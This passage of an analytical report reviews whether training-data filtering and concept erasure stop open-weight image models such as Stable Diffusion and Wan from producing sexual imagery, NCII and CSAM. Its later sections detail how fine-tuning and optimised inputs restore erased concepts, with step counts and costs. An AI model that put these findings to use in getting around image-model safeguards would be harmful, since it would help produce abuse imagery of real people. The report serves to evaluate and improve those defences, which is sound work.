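SDXL, released later, also changed the text encoding, broke compatibility with older LoRAs and needed considerably more memory, yet users made tens of thousands of models with it. Those inconveniences alone therefore probably don't explain version 2's failure. But SDXL's much better pictures gave users a reason to put up with them, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

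Some users gave their own reasons. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post saying that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another complained about celebrities and artists as well as sexual content. A few posts can't show how common each reason was, but they make it hard to argue that the filter was irrelevant.

Controlled experiments are better evidence that the training data matters. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared models trained on different proportions of unsafe images. When that proportion rose from zero to 1.2%, the share of unsafe outputs rose from about 16% to about 20%. A model three times the size gave almost the same results. These totals combine several kinds of unsafe content, including hate and self-harm, which barely responded to the training data. Nudity and sexual content responded strongly, so the effect on sexual images alone was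 probably larger than four percentage points. OpenAI's test with two copies of GLIDE, described earlier, also suggested that the data matters.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1 still produced nude images in response to a standard set of test prompts, and concludes that simple filtering of the dataset is insufficient. That conclusion goes too far, because Stability AI trained version 2.1 further with the filter threshold loosened to 0.98. The result is better evidence about a loose filter than about the strict one used for version 2.0.

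All the Civitai counts also cover sexual content in general, most of which may involve invented characters. Kamachee and colleagues could not search for NCII without legal and ethical problems, so they assume that a model's popularity for sexual content indicates its popularity for NCII. The assumption is reasonable, since a model that cannot draw a naked body is of little use for either purpose. But they acknowledge that some popular sexual models specialise in cartoon characters, and the 37,075 sexual models therefore cannot all be counted as tools for abusing real people.

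### Wan's undisclosed filter

Alibaba also says it filtered the training data for its Wan video models, but they still became a leading tool for making sexual videos. Cui and colleagues traced about two thirds of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan.

Kamachee and colleagues compared Wan with nine other popular families of open-weight video models. They divided each family's share of the sexual search results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere.

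| Where they searched | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on six Reddit forums | 40% | 16% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive | 62% | 41% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% | 1.04 |

Among the videos, Wan accounts for nearly all the sexual results and nearly all the others, so its lead mostly reflects its general popularity. That popularity comes from ordinary causes such as performance and modest hardware requirements. *Wan* (2025) reports that the 14-billion-parameter version beat existing open models in Alibaba's tests, and that the smaller version needs only 8.19 GB of VRAM. On Reddit, Wan's shares of the sexual and other results differ much more, although Stable Video Diffusion had a slightly larger share of the sexual results than Wan, at 46%.

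Alibaba describes the filter in one sentence. It states that an internal model scored all the training data and that the company used the scores to "systematically evaluate and filter inappropriate content". It gives no threshold, error rates or definition of inappropriate. Alibaba reports that the first round of filtering removed about half of the original data, but that round also removed blurry, overexposed and very short clips, among other things, so the figure doesn't show how much sexual material the company found. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

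They conclude that the filtering "appears not to have been a strong safeguard". This fairly describes the outcome, since whatever Alibaba did failed to keep people from using Wan for sexual videos, but it does not establish that the filter was weak. Alibaba may have chosen a high threshold, or its classifier may have missed a lot. The filter may also have worked well, with hobbyists later training the model on what it lacked, since Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that make video models better at sexual content. And because Wan can animate an uploaded picture, some of the sexual content may come from the picture. The search results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

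Comparing the other developers doesn't help much in deciding between them. Four of the ten developers, including Alibaba, mention filtering their training data, each in less than a paragraph. The other three developers' models have ratios below 1 on every measure, but so do three models whose developers mention no filtering. One of those three is mainly a tool for restoring old footage.

Because Wan's weights are public, a researcher can test the unmodified model without Alibaba's help by giving it a fixed set of prompts and counting how often it produces nudity. This would show what Wan could do on the day of its release, but not how much the filter had contributed, because there is no unfiltered copy of Wan to compare it with. That makes disclosure important. Stability AI published its thresholds, so anyone can see that it moved from 0.1 to 0.98.

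### Filtering while version 1.5 was still available

When users protested about Stable Diffusion 2.0, a moderator of a community for AI-made sexual images argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting particular things. Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, answered that people could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, The Decoder reports. He was right, but this meant users could undo the safeguard. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) later found that even perfect filtering does not withstand fine-tuning.

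Yet Civitai's users made only 186 sexual models from version 2, probably because version 1.5 was free, could already generate nudity and was about as good in other respects. The low number therefore doesn't show that the filter was hard to undo.

The Civitai counts also don't show that people made fewer sexual images overall. Users who found version 2.0 useless for making them could go back to version 1.5, and the counts don't distinguish those who did from those who gave up. Most probably went back. The filter kept version 2.0 from adding much to the supply of sexual images, but it could not reduce the supply from older models.

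A filter would have more influence if the filtered model were clearly better than the unfiltered ones, because users would then have to give up quality to make sexual images. Users didn't face that tradeoff with version 2, which was no more attractive than version 1.5. SDXL was the first Stable Diffusion model with a large enough advantage to create that tradeoff, and users built 19,015 sexual models on it.

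## An experiment in filtering children out of training data

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. A developer who wants to prevent AI-generated CSAM could instead filter out pictures of children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Ana-Maria Creţu, Klim Kireev and colleagues, tests how well this works. They published it in December 2025, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted it for 2026. Unlike the Civitai counts, it is a controlled experiment, in which the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data had been filtered.

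### Why separate children from sexual images

The idea comes from child-safety groups. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human, advises developers of open-source models to avoid training the same model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. Thorn rates the expected impact as "significant" and argues that keeping the two apart makes a model harder to misuse, even after fine-tuning, and less likely to produce CSAM from an innocent prompt. A later one-page guide from Thorn repeats the advice.

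*All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) names ten companies that joined the effort, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai. The relevant principle is only to "address the risk" of having both kinds of pictures in one dataset, so a company can endorse it without removing either.

The advice rests on image models' ability to combine things they learned from different pictures. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied this with simple synthetic images. The model first memorised its training data and then learned to draw combinations less and less like it. "Multiplicatively" means that the success rates of the separate skills multiply. If a model gets each of two features right half the time, it gets both right about a quarter of the time. At 90% each, it gets both right 81% of the time. The ability to combine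 features can therefore seem to appear suddenly, although each skill has improved gradually.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) showed the same effect in *Position* with photographs of faces. Some people in the training data had blonde hair and others wore glasses, but nobody had both. The models still drew blonde people with glasses. The combination appeared in about 0.1% of the generated images when the models were trained with 750 pictures of glasses, and in 1.5% when they were trained with 1,000.

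A threshold like this suggests that an imperfect filter could work if it leaves few enough examples. But those percentages measure how often a model combines the features without any steering. When Kale and colleagues steered the model towards a similar combination, black hair and glasses, it produced both in about 9% of images after training on only 64 pictures of glasses alongside 4,000 of black hair. They conclude that partial cleaning "may be effective, though the bar is high". The 9% figure is more relevant to misuse because an offender would also steer the model.

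### Which pictures to remove

CSAM combines a child with sexually explicit conduct, and a developer can try to remove either from the training data. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children because "under 18" is a clearer definition than "sexually explicit". Removing all people would be more thorough. OpenAI once trained a version of GLIDE without pictures of people, and its researchers could not get it to draw any. However, few customers would want an image model that can't draw people.

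The researchers could not test their filter on CSAM, which is illegal to make even for research, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. The child represents what the developer removes from the training data, and the glasses represent nudity, which the model can still learn from pictures of adults. Glasses also change how recognisable a person is and how old they look, as nudity can.

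### The security game

The experiment treats misuse as a game between an attacker and the model's developer, an approach borrowed from cryptography. The attacker can alter the model before choosing a prompt and generating an image, and wins if the image has the properties they want. In the simplest version, the image only has to show a child wearing glasses, but the rules can also require a certain age, style or identity.

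Nobody can try every prompt and every way of altering a model. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask how long one particular attacker would need, and count the model as secure against that attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model. It is zero for someone who uses the model as released.
- t₂ is the time it takes to generate one image and check it.
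- Q is the number of attempts that gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.
- t_max is how long the developer wants the model to hold out, for example 20 years.

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is therefore the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If Q is 12, twelve attempts give at least a 95% chance of one success and eleven do not, so the success rate per attempt, r, lies between 1 − 0.05^(1/12) (22.1%) and 1 − 0.05^(1/11) (23.8%). More than one attempt in five succeeds, and the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within three attempts.

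Resisting attempts for 20 years would require a far lower success rate. At ten seconds per attempt, an attacker could make about 63 million attempts in that time, so r would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. Even then, an attacker with several graphics cards could succeed sooner.

Closed and open-weight models need different protection under this formula. Most users of a closed model can't alter it, so its operator can concentrate on making Q very large. With an open-weight model, the attacker spends t₁ once and can then generate as many images as they like from the altered version. The researchers say such a model needs a t₁ close to t_max, so that altering it takes about as much effort as training a new one. Existing methods take less than an hour, and 20 years is about 175,000 hours.

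### How many children the filter missed

A filter can remove only the images of children that software detects. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on a benchmark they had built with others, presented in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). It contains 10,000 hand-labelled, captioned pictures of people, 1,675 of which show a child. These include paintings and pictures that show only part of a child's body, because a model can learn from those as well.

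Captions alone were a poor way to find pictures of children. A search for "child" or "children" found only about one in ten of the pictures that showed a child, and a language model that read the captions found 58.8%. The best software that used only the picture found 87.9%, and the best method overall, which used both picture and caption, found 93.9%.

That method also wrongly flagged 35.0% of the pictures that showed people but no children. This was partly because it matched parts of words, so a search for "brat" also found "celebration". The researchers accepted these errors because they wanted to miss as few children as possible.

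CC3M, one of the two collections used for training, contains about 2.3 million captioned web pictures, of which about 7% show a child. The filter removed 27.2% of the collection, so roughly three quarters of the pictures it removed had no child in them. It still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children.

In a collection of a billion pictures with the same share of children, the best method would miss about 4.3 million pictures that include children. It would probably do worse in practice, because CC3M's compilers cleaned up its captions and most web captions are messier.

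The other training collection, LAION-Face, contains 34.3 million pictures in which software had detected a face. The most accurate method there found 92.4% of the children, but it relied on commercial services. Running it on the whole collection would have cost about $23,400 and taken nearly 33 years if pictures were processed one at a time. The researchers instead used the same filter as for CC3M, which found 87.3% of the children. It left about 519,000 pictures of children, or about 2% of the filtered data, compared with 0.6% for CC3M.

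Other researchers have reported software that finds 99% of children, but they tested it only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and did not count drawings.

### What the filtered models could still draw

For each collection, Creţu and colleagues trained two models based on the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x, one on all the pictures and one on those left after filtering. They then tried to generate pictures of a child wearing glasses, first with prompts they wrote themselves and then with prompts improved by a language model. They also tested the models trained on filtered data after briefly fine-tuning them on ordinary pictures of children.

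The researchers paid 1,135 people online to judge 2,400 images. At least three people rated each image, on a scale from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). Any rating above zero counted as a success. The raters also estimated the age of the person in each image.

| Attack on the filtered model | Attempts needed (Q), CC3M | Attempts needed (Q), LAION-Face | Increase in apparent age, CC3M | Increase in apparent age, LAION-Face |
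|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own prompts | 12 | 9 | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Prompts improved by a language model | 9 | 7 | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Fine-tuning, then researchers' own prompts | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

When the model was used as released, the filter did lower the average rating with the researchers' own prompts, by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 points for LAION-Face. But a home graphics card can generate a dozen images in a few minutes, so needing more attempts is hardly an obstacle.

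The change in age is more substantial. Children in the unfiltered models' images looked seven or eight on average, while those in the filtered models' images looked about 15. Q counts both equally as successes. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, so the filter would not have prevented the crime. But an attacker who wanted an image of a young child would have needed more attempts than the table shows. The game's rules allow for such an attacker, but the researchers did not calculate Q for one.

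Fine-tuning removed most of this effect too. The number of attempts was the same as for the unfiltered model or one higher, and more than half of the age difference disappeared. The fine-tuning pictures were not selected to show glasses. The model relearned what children look like and could add glasses from its original training. An offender with a model that can draw naked adults would likewise not need existing abuse material.

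### Pictures of a particular child

Filtering had no measurable effect on personalisation, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model one person's appearance. The researchers used three child actors who had become famous too late to appear in the training data, so they were as unfamiliar to the models as any private child. For filtered and unfiltered models, raters were about equally confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses and that it was the right child.

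This test was much smaller. The researchers thought it wrong to show strangers identifiable pictures of children who had not consented, so five people from their own circle rated 120 images. With a sample this small, a modest effect could go undetected. For CC3M, the margin of error allows for a drop in confidence of up to about 0.8 points, still only a third of the drop they measured for ordinary prompts.

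The result makes sense because personalisation supplies what the filter removed. So filtering probably does least to protect real children whose photographs an offender already has, including the abuse victims and child actors for whom the IWF found likeness models on a dark web forum.

### A character invented after the training

The filter in these tests missed some children, so a better one might have worked. To find out what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon. It could not have been in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it first appeared in a game in November 2022, after that model was trained.

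The researchers could not get the model to draw Sprigatito without fine-tuning. They tried its name and 20 written descriptions, five times each. A perfect filter can therefore be an obstacle to people who use a model as released.

After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, however, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model, so the researchers scrambled the letters and repeated the test. With the scrambled name, the model needed more extensive fine-tuning but then drew the character wearing glasses in 85 of 100 images.

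Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a full-scale model, so this test avoids one weakness of the main experiment, whose models were trained on far fewer pictures. A cartoon cat is still an imperfect stand-in for children in general, because it has one fixed appearance, while a model trained without pictures of children would have to learn many faces, bodies and ages. The test therefore does not show how quickly a model could learn the whole category. It more closely matches the case of an offender who wants pictures of one particular child, which also involves teaching the model a single new subject.

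### Effects on playgrounds, mothers and women

Filtering out pictures that include children also removes pictures of many other things. Thorn had warned that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly could make a model worse at harmless tasks. Creţu and colleagues tested this with 50 images for each of the words "playground", "mother" and "woman".

The LAION-Face model became much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are usually children's, so the filter probably removed most of those pictures. The CC3M model did not get significantly worse, presumably because its data still included pictures of empty playgrounds.

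Filtering made mothers look about 12 years older in the CC3M model's pictures and 9 years older in the LAION-Face model's. Pictures of young mothers often include a small child, so the filter probably removed more of these than of pictures of older mothers. The CC3M model also became better at drawing a recognisable adult woman when asked for a mother, perhaps because its training pictures contained fewer children.

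In the detailed results, the filter did not significantly change the ages of women generated with the word "woman" for either collection, although the paper's summary suggests that it also made young women harder to generate with that word. The only significant change was that the filtered LAION-Face model more often drew women in the style of a painting or a doll.

A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss effects like these.

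The researchers also tried filters that discarded fewer harmless pictures but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, these filters largely corrected the ages of mothers and the style of pictures of women. On CC3M, they made playgrounds harder for the model to draw and mothers more likely to look painted. A larger dataset would probably keep enough pictures of playgrounds for the model to learn from, but it would still have too few young mothers relative to older ones.

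### Whether filtering gives open-weight models "no protection"

Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering currently offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". The first version of *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* stated more broadly that filtering "does not prevent T2I [text-to-image] models from outputting CSAM". The newer wording is better because it distinguishes between the two kinds of model, and because the experiment did not involve any CSAM.

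The conclusion contradicts part of Thorn's advice. Thorn recommended separation specifically for open-source models and expected it to hinder fine-tuning, but in the experiment, brief fine-tuning undid nearly all of the protection.

These results may not hold at full scale, because the models learned from at most 34 million pictures, while Stable Diffusion learned from billions. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at that scale, because the filter would miss more children and larger models are better at combining concepts. They point out that Q was lower for LAION-Face than for the smaller CC3M. But LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces, and its filtered version had more than three times the share of children, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

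*No Safe Dose* gives some reason to doubt that the size of the dataset matters so much. In its experiment, a model trained on one million pictures produced unsafe images about as often as one trained on eight million with the same share of unsafe pictures. If the same holds for pictures of children, a model trained on a billion pictures, 0.6% of them showing children, would be no easier to misuse than one trained on a small dataset with the same share.

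The two experiments agree on the main point. *No Safe Dose* used a 1.2-billion-parameter model, somewhat larger than Stable Diffusion 1.x. Removing every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged still left 13.6% of the model's output unsafe, mostly in response to prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. Fine-tuning a filtered model on entirely safe pictures raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from switching from synthetic to real pictures, since models trained on real pictures were less safe from the start. Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a filter's effect.

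A bigger uncertainty is whether the results for glasses apply to CSAM. Glasses cover a small part of the face, and the model had seen them on many adults. Naked bodies differ more between adults and children, in both anatomy and pose, so what a model learns from one may not transfer as easily to the other. Filtering could then protect better against CSAM than it did against glasses. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this. They also removed only images of children. If a developer removed sexual images as well, an attacker would have to restore two abilities, and the experiment did not test how much longer that would take.

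The phrase "no protection" also assumes an attacker who is willing to fine-tune. That assumption is reasonable for CSAM offenders, who already take serious risks and share tools with one another. Once one of them has altered a model, others can download it without learning to fine-tune. People who only run the original model do face an obstacle, though a small one with today's filters.

Filtering may also reduce the number of sexual images of children that a model produces by accident, which was one of Thorn's reasons for recommending it. The experiment did not measure this, because all its prompts for children with glasses were deliberate attempts to produce them. A developer could still have good reason to separate the two kinds of pictures, but should not expect this to stop someone who retrains the model.

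## Removing sexual content from a trained model so that it stays removed

A developer who has already trained a model on sexual images can still try concept removal, which costs far less than filtering the data and training again. But it is hard to make the removal last once other people can retrain the model.

### Steering the model towards a neutral picture

The best-known early method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the original model to teach an altered copy. ESD freezes one copy of the denoising network, ε̂₀, and trains another, ε̂, so that for a noisy picture xₜ, noise level t and unwanted caption c

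ε̂(xₜ, t, c) ≈ ε̂₀(xₜ, t) − η · [ε̂₀(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂₀(xₜ, t)]

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- ε̂₀(xₜ, t) is the original network's estimate without any caption, which is the neutral output.
- The bracket is the difference the unwanted caption makes to that estimate.
- η sets how hard the altered network pushes away from the concept.

If η is zero, the altered model responds to the unwanted caption as it would to a blank one. Suppose the original estimate for one number in the grid is 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it. The caption adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. ESD needs only words that describe the concept, not example images, because the frozen copy supplies the targets. This helps when a developer may not legally possess such images.

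Later methods use other training objectives or change other parts of the network. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, write the general aim as finding weights θ that minimise

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ)

L_harm falls as the model gets worse at generating the forbidden content. R rises as its behaviour on harmless prompts moves away from the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two.

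### Destroying knowledge or avoiding it

A model that has stopped generating images of a concept may have lost the ability to generate them, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case destruction-based removal, which makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. They call the second guidance-based avoidance, which changes how the model responds to captions so that naming the concept no longer produces it.

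Lu and colleagues used seven methods to remove ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did not test sexual content. They used classifiers to measure how often the removed concept appeared, first with ordinary prompts and then with inputs optimised by an automated search to bring it back. The last column shows how well the altered models still generated other content.

| Method | Concept appears, ordinary prompt | Concept appears, optimised input | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
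|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, text-related layers only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole denoising network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts. A developer who ran only that test would probably choose UCE, which did the least damage to unrelated concepts, but the optimised inputs brought the removed concept back in 71% of the pictures made after UCE. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at the concept, resisted these inputs almost completely but left the model much worse at everything else.

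The methods ranked differently in other tests. In one, the original model began a picture and the altered model finished it. When the original had completed 10 of the 50 steps, the removed concept appeared in 62% of pictures with UCE, 21% with STEREO and 3% with gradient ascent. This would be useless as an attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it directly, but it shows that STEREO had left more knowledge of the concept in the model than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues therefore describe methods as leaning towards destruction or avoidance, without a sharp line between them.

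None of these tests changed the model's weights, so even a method that passes them all may not survive further training.

### How removed concepts return

Removed concepts often come back when somebody trains the model on something else. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and found that fine-tuning the models on seemingly unrelated images could unintentionally revive them.

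Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Safety Alignment Backfires* by using ESD to remove sexual content from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuning the model on pictures of Pokémon characters. When both stages used LoRA, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both stages adjusted all the weights, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. In a version that mixed the two training methods, it fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%, although the share with nudity rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how the developer and the user each train the model. With another removal method, which suppressed sexual content more aggressively, the unsafe share reached as much as 70%.

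The unsafe images appeared early, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their original state, before the model learns the new subject. They found some support for this when they subtracted the weight changes made during fine-tuning from the original model. It then produced less nudity, apparently because those changes were the reverse of the removal.

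They propose storing the removal in a separate LoRA, detaching it while the user trains the model, and reattaching it afterwards. This would help an illustrator who wants to keep the protection. It would not stop a user who wants sexual images, because that user can leave out the LoRA as easily as an output filter.

Deliberate retraining restores the removed ability even faster. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 training steps (adjustments of the weights) on harmful images largely restored it. In *PATRONUS* (2025), Li, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on 200 captioned sexual images. ESD failed after about two steps and SafeGen, a 2024 method, after about ten. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reversed leading removal methods.

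### Training against a simulated attacker

Researchers have responded with methods that try to build in relearning resistance. Many of them solve one problem inside another:

minimise L_harm(θ′) + α · R(θ), where θ′ = Attack(θ)

Developers can defend against relearning by simulating the attack during training. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on forbidden images, as an attacker would. They then measure how well the copy generates such images and adjust the original weights θ so that the next simulated attack is less effective. A second term in the training objective protects ordinary use. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) is an early example of this defence.

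The calculation is difficult because it must determine how a small change in the starting weights would affect the weights at the end of the attack. Computing this exactly requires working back through every step of the simulated training, which takes an impractical amount of memory, so much of the research concerns shortcuts.

Li, Gu and colleagues call their method ResAlign. It adds a penalty for whatever harmful ability the model regains:

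L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [L_harm(θ′) − L_harm(θ)]

The two terms in L_harm(θ) combine, which leaves

(1 − β) · L_harm(θ) + β · L_harm(θ′) + α · R(θ)

With β = 0, only the model's behaviour at release counts. With β = 1, only its behaviour after fine-tuning does.

ResAlign's shortcut is to assume that fine-tuning ends close to where it started. The method treats the fine-tuned weights as the w that minimises

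L_FT(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / 2γ

where L_FT is the error on the user's own pictures and the second part penalises distance from the starting point. The software can then estimate the effect of a change in θ from the end point alone. This assumption suits a hobbyist who briefly trains a model on a few pictures of a pet. It suits a determined attacker less well, because he can keep training and move the weights much further.

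Li, Gu and colleagues tested ResAlign on several diffusion models, with a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods. They report that its protection lasted better than that of earlier methods, including when some of the user's pictures were harmful and when the attacker adapted to the defence. It also largely preserved ordinary image quality and the ability to learn new subjects. But beating the earlier methods is a modest achievement, since harmless training brought some of the models they protected close to their original level of harmfulness. ResAlign's most convincing use is to keep users from undoing a safeguard by accident.

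### GIFT and its 2,500 steps

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, also work at two levels, but without a simulated attacker. GIFT alternates between training on harmless pictures, which preserves ordinary quality, and damaging the model's handling of forbidden ones. The damage has two parts:

L_immunise = L_max + β · L_noise

L_max makes the network worse at estimating the noise in forbidden pictures. L_noise pushes the network's internal signals for those pictures towards random values.

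The second part is there because a network can produce a bad picture while its inner layers still represent the content well. If x is the forbidden picture, z the signal in an inner layer and y the output, information theory gives

I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The output can't contain more information about the picture than the inner layer does. Removing the information from the inner layer therefore removes it from the output as well, but spoiling the output alone may leave the inner layer intact, and later training then only has to reconnect it.

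Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then attacked the model with DreamBooth and LoRA. For sexual content, the model still produced noise or failed pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues summarise this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps". The evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeded.

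In the more detailed tests on art styles, ESD lost its protection against Van Gogh's style within 100 steps. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the attacker's training pictures, but it still could not paint a cat in that style. An attacker gains little from a model that only copies pictures he already has, but GIFT's resistance did weaken well before step 2,500, at least for painting styles.

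GIFT appears to reduce ordinary image quality only slightly. On harmless subjects, it scored close to the unprotected model on image similarity and on how well pictures matched their prompts. It did much better than IMMA, an earlier defence that does simulate an attacker and that left the model worse at learning anything. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that quality may still suffer where harmless and forbidden pictures look alike. Swimwear and medical illustrations are plausible examples.

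Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless landscape improved both GIFT's picture quality and its resistance to relearning sexual content. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for ESD, and Abdalla and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

An attack of 2,500 steps would take only 21 to 83 minutes if each step takes between half a second and two seconds, which is plausible for a model this small. At Spheron's rental rate of $0.67 an hour for a graphics card, it would cost between 23 and 93 cents. An attacker could afford to run it many times, and would need to succeed only once before sharing the result. The experiment with child filtering used 20 years as an example of how long a developer might want a model to resist attack.

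The test also used weak attackers. Abdalla and colleagues had only 40 sexual images, divided between the defence and the attack. If the attacker got half and used one per step, the model was trained on each picture about 125 times in 2,500 steps, which encourages memorisation. Someone with thousands of varied pictures might do much better. Abdalla and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who knew how GIFT worked and planned around it, and they say more sophisticated methods could get past it.

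### Patronus and its breaking point

Li, Pang and colleagues looked for where their defence, Patronus, fails. Patronus protects two parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4: the denoising network and the image decoder, which turns the compressed picture into pixels. It retrains the decoder to return a blank image for sexual content. This works like an output filter, but it is built into the weights, so a user can't just switch it off. Patronus then trains both parts against simulated attackers, whose methods vary from round to round.

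Without any fine-tuning, Patronus worked very well. Li, Pang and colleagues tried three sets of prompts designed to provoke sexual images and had four people judge the results. The attacks succeeded against the original model for 40% to 85% of the prompts, against ESD for 5% to 28%, and against Patronus for 1% to 3%.

It also survived the 200 captioned images that had quickly defeated ESD and SafeGen. In a harder test, Patronus held as long as the attacker used fewer than 2,000 images and 500 steps. Beyond that it began to fail and occasionally produced sexual images. Li, Pang and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as before. The earlier defences had failed within 20 steps, however, and 25 times a few seconds is still only minutes. (Steps that process many pictures at once take longer, so the comparison with GIFT's 2,500 is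 rough.)

Unlike the GIFT experiment, this one included attackers who knew about the defence. Li, Pang and colleagues attacked each protected part by training it in various ways, with the other part left unprotected. They judged most of these attacks by the model's error on sexual images, reasoning that a model with a high error can't draw them. The error always stayed above the original model's, but it came close in some attacks on the denoising network. In the most successful attack on the decoder, it was still falling at the last measurement they list, after 50 steps, so a longer attack might have lowered it further.

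The defence reduced ordinary image quality very little. FID, a standard measure on which lower is better, rose from 23.4 to 23.6, and the defence blocked about 1% of harmless requests. Averages like these can hide damage to particular subjects, as they did when researchers filtered images of children out of training data. A careful test would separately check innocent pictures that show a lot of bare skin.

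### Independent tests and results from 2026

The developers of GIFT, ResAlign and Patronus all tested their own methods, as is normal for new research, but defences of this kind have tended to do worse when outsiders test them. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outsiders attack such defences, the best withstand only around several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and image models could behave differently.

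Casper and colleagues doubt that even a much better result would be enough. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether having to collect training data would slow attackers down. It probably would not for adult sexual content, which is abundant on the web.

Work published in 2026 hasn't changed the situation much. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that thorough removal tends to damage a model because erasing every trace of a concept with existing methods requires such a large change to the weights that it disrupts other concepts. *AEGIS* tries to avoid this by choosing a better target for the removal. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) notes that many removal methods still leave traces of the concept.

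*Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) sets the goal of "erasure persistence", meaning that a removal should survive ordinary fine-tuning that isn't aimed at the removed concept. This goal is sensible and probably more achievable than stopping someone who is determined to restore the concept. It would protect people who fine-tune a model and don't want it to produce nudity unexpectedly. It would do much less to prevent NCII, because the people who make it want the removed ability back.

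Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that most removal methods are brittle, but argue that existing ones still create a barrier without significantly harming ordinary use. This is fair for people who run the released model unchanged, since the better methods block nearly all direct requests. But one person can currently overcome the barrier in minutes or hours by fine-tuning the model, and anyone who downloads the fine-tuned version avoids it too.

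GIFT and Patronus also protect models that anyone can already download in their original form, so a developer would have to apply such a method to a new model before releasing it. The computation required shouldn't be an obstacle, because both methods need only a few thousand training steps, a tiny fraction of those needed to train a model from scratch.

### What developers report

Black Forest Labs has described its safeguards in more detail than most developers of open-weight image models. For FLUX.2, it combined filtered training data with extra training against NCII and CSAM. But the outside evaluation before release did not include fine-tuning, so it does not show how long this protection would last if users trained the model further.

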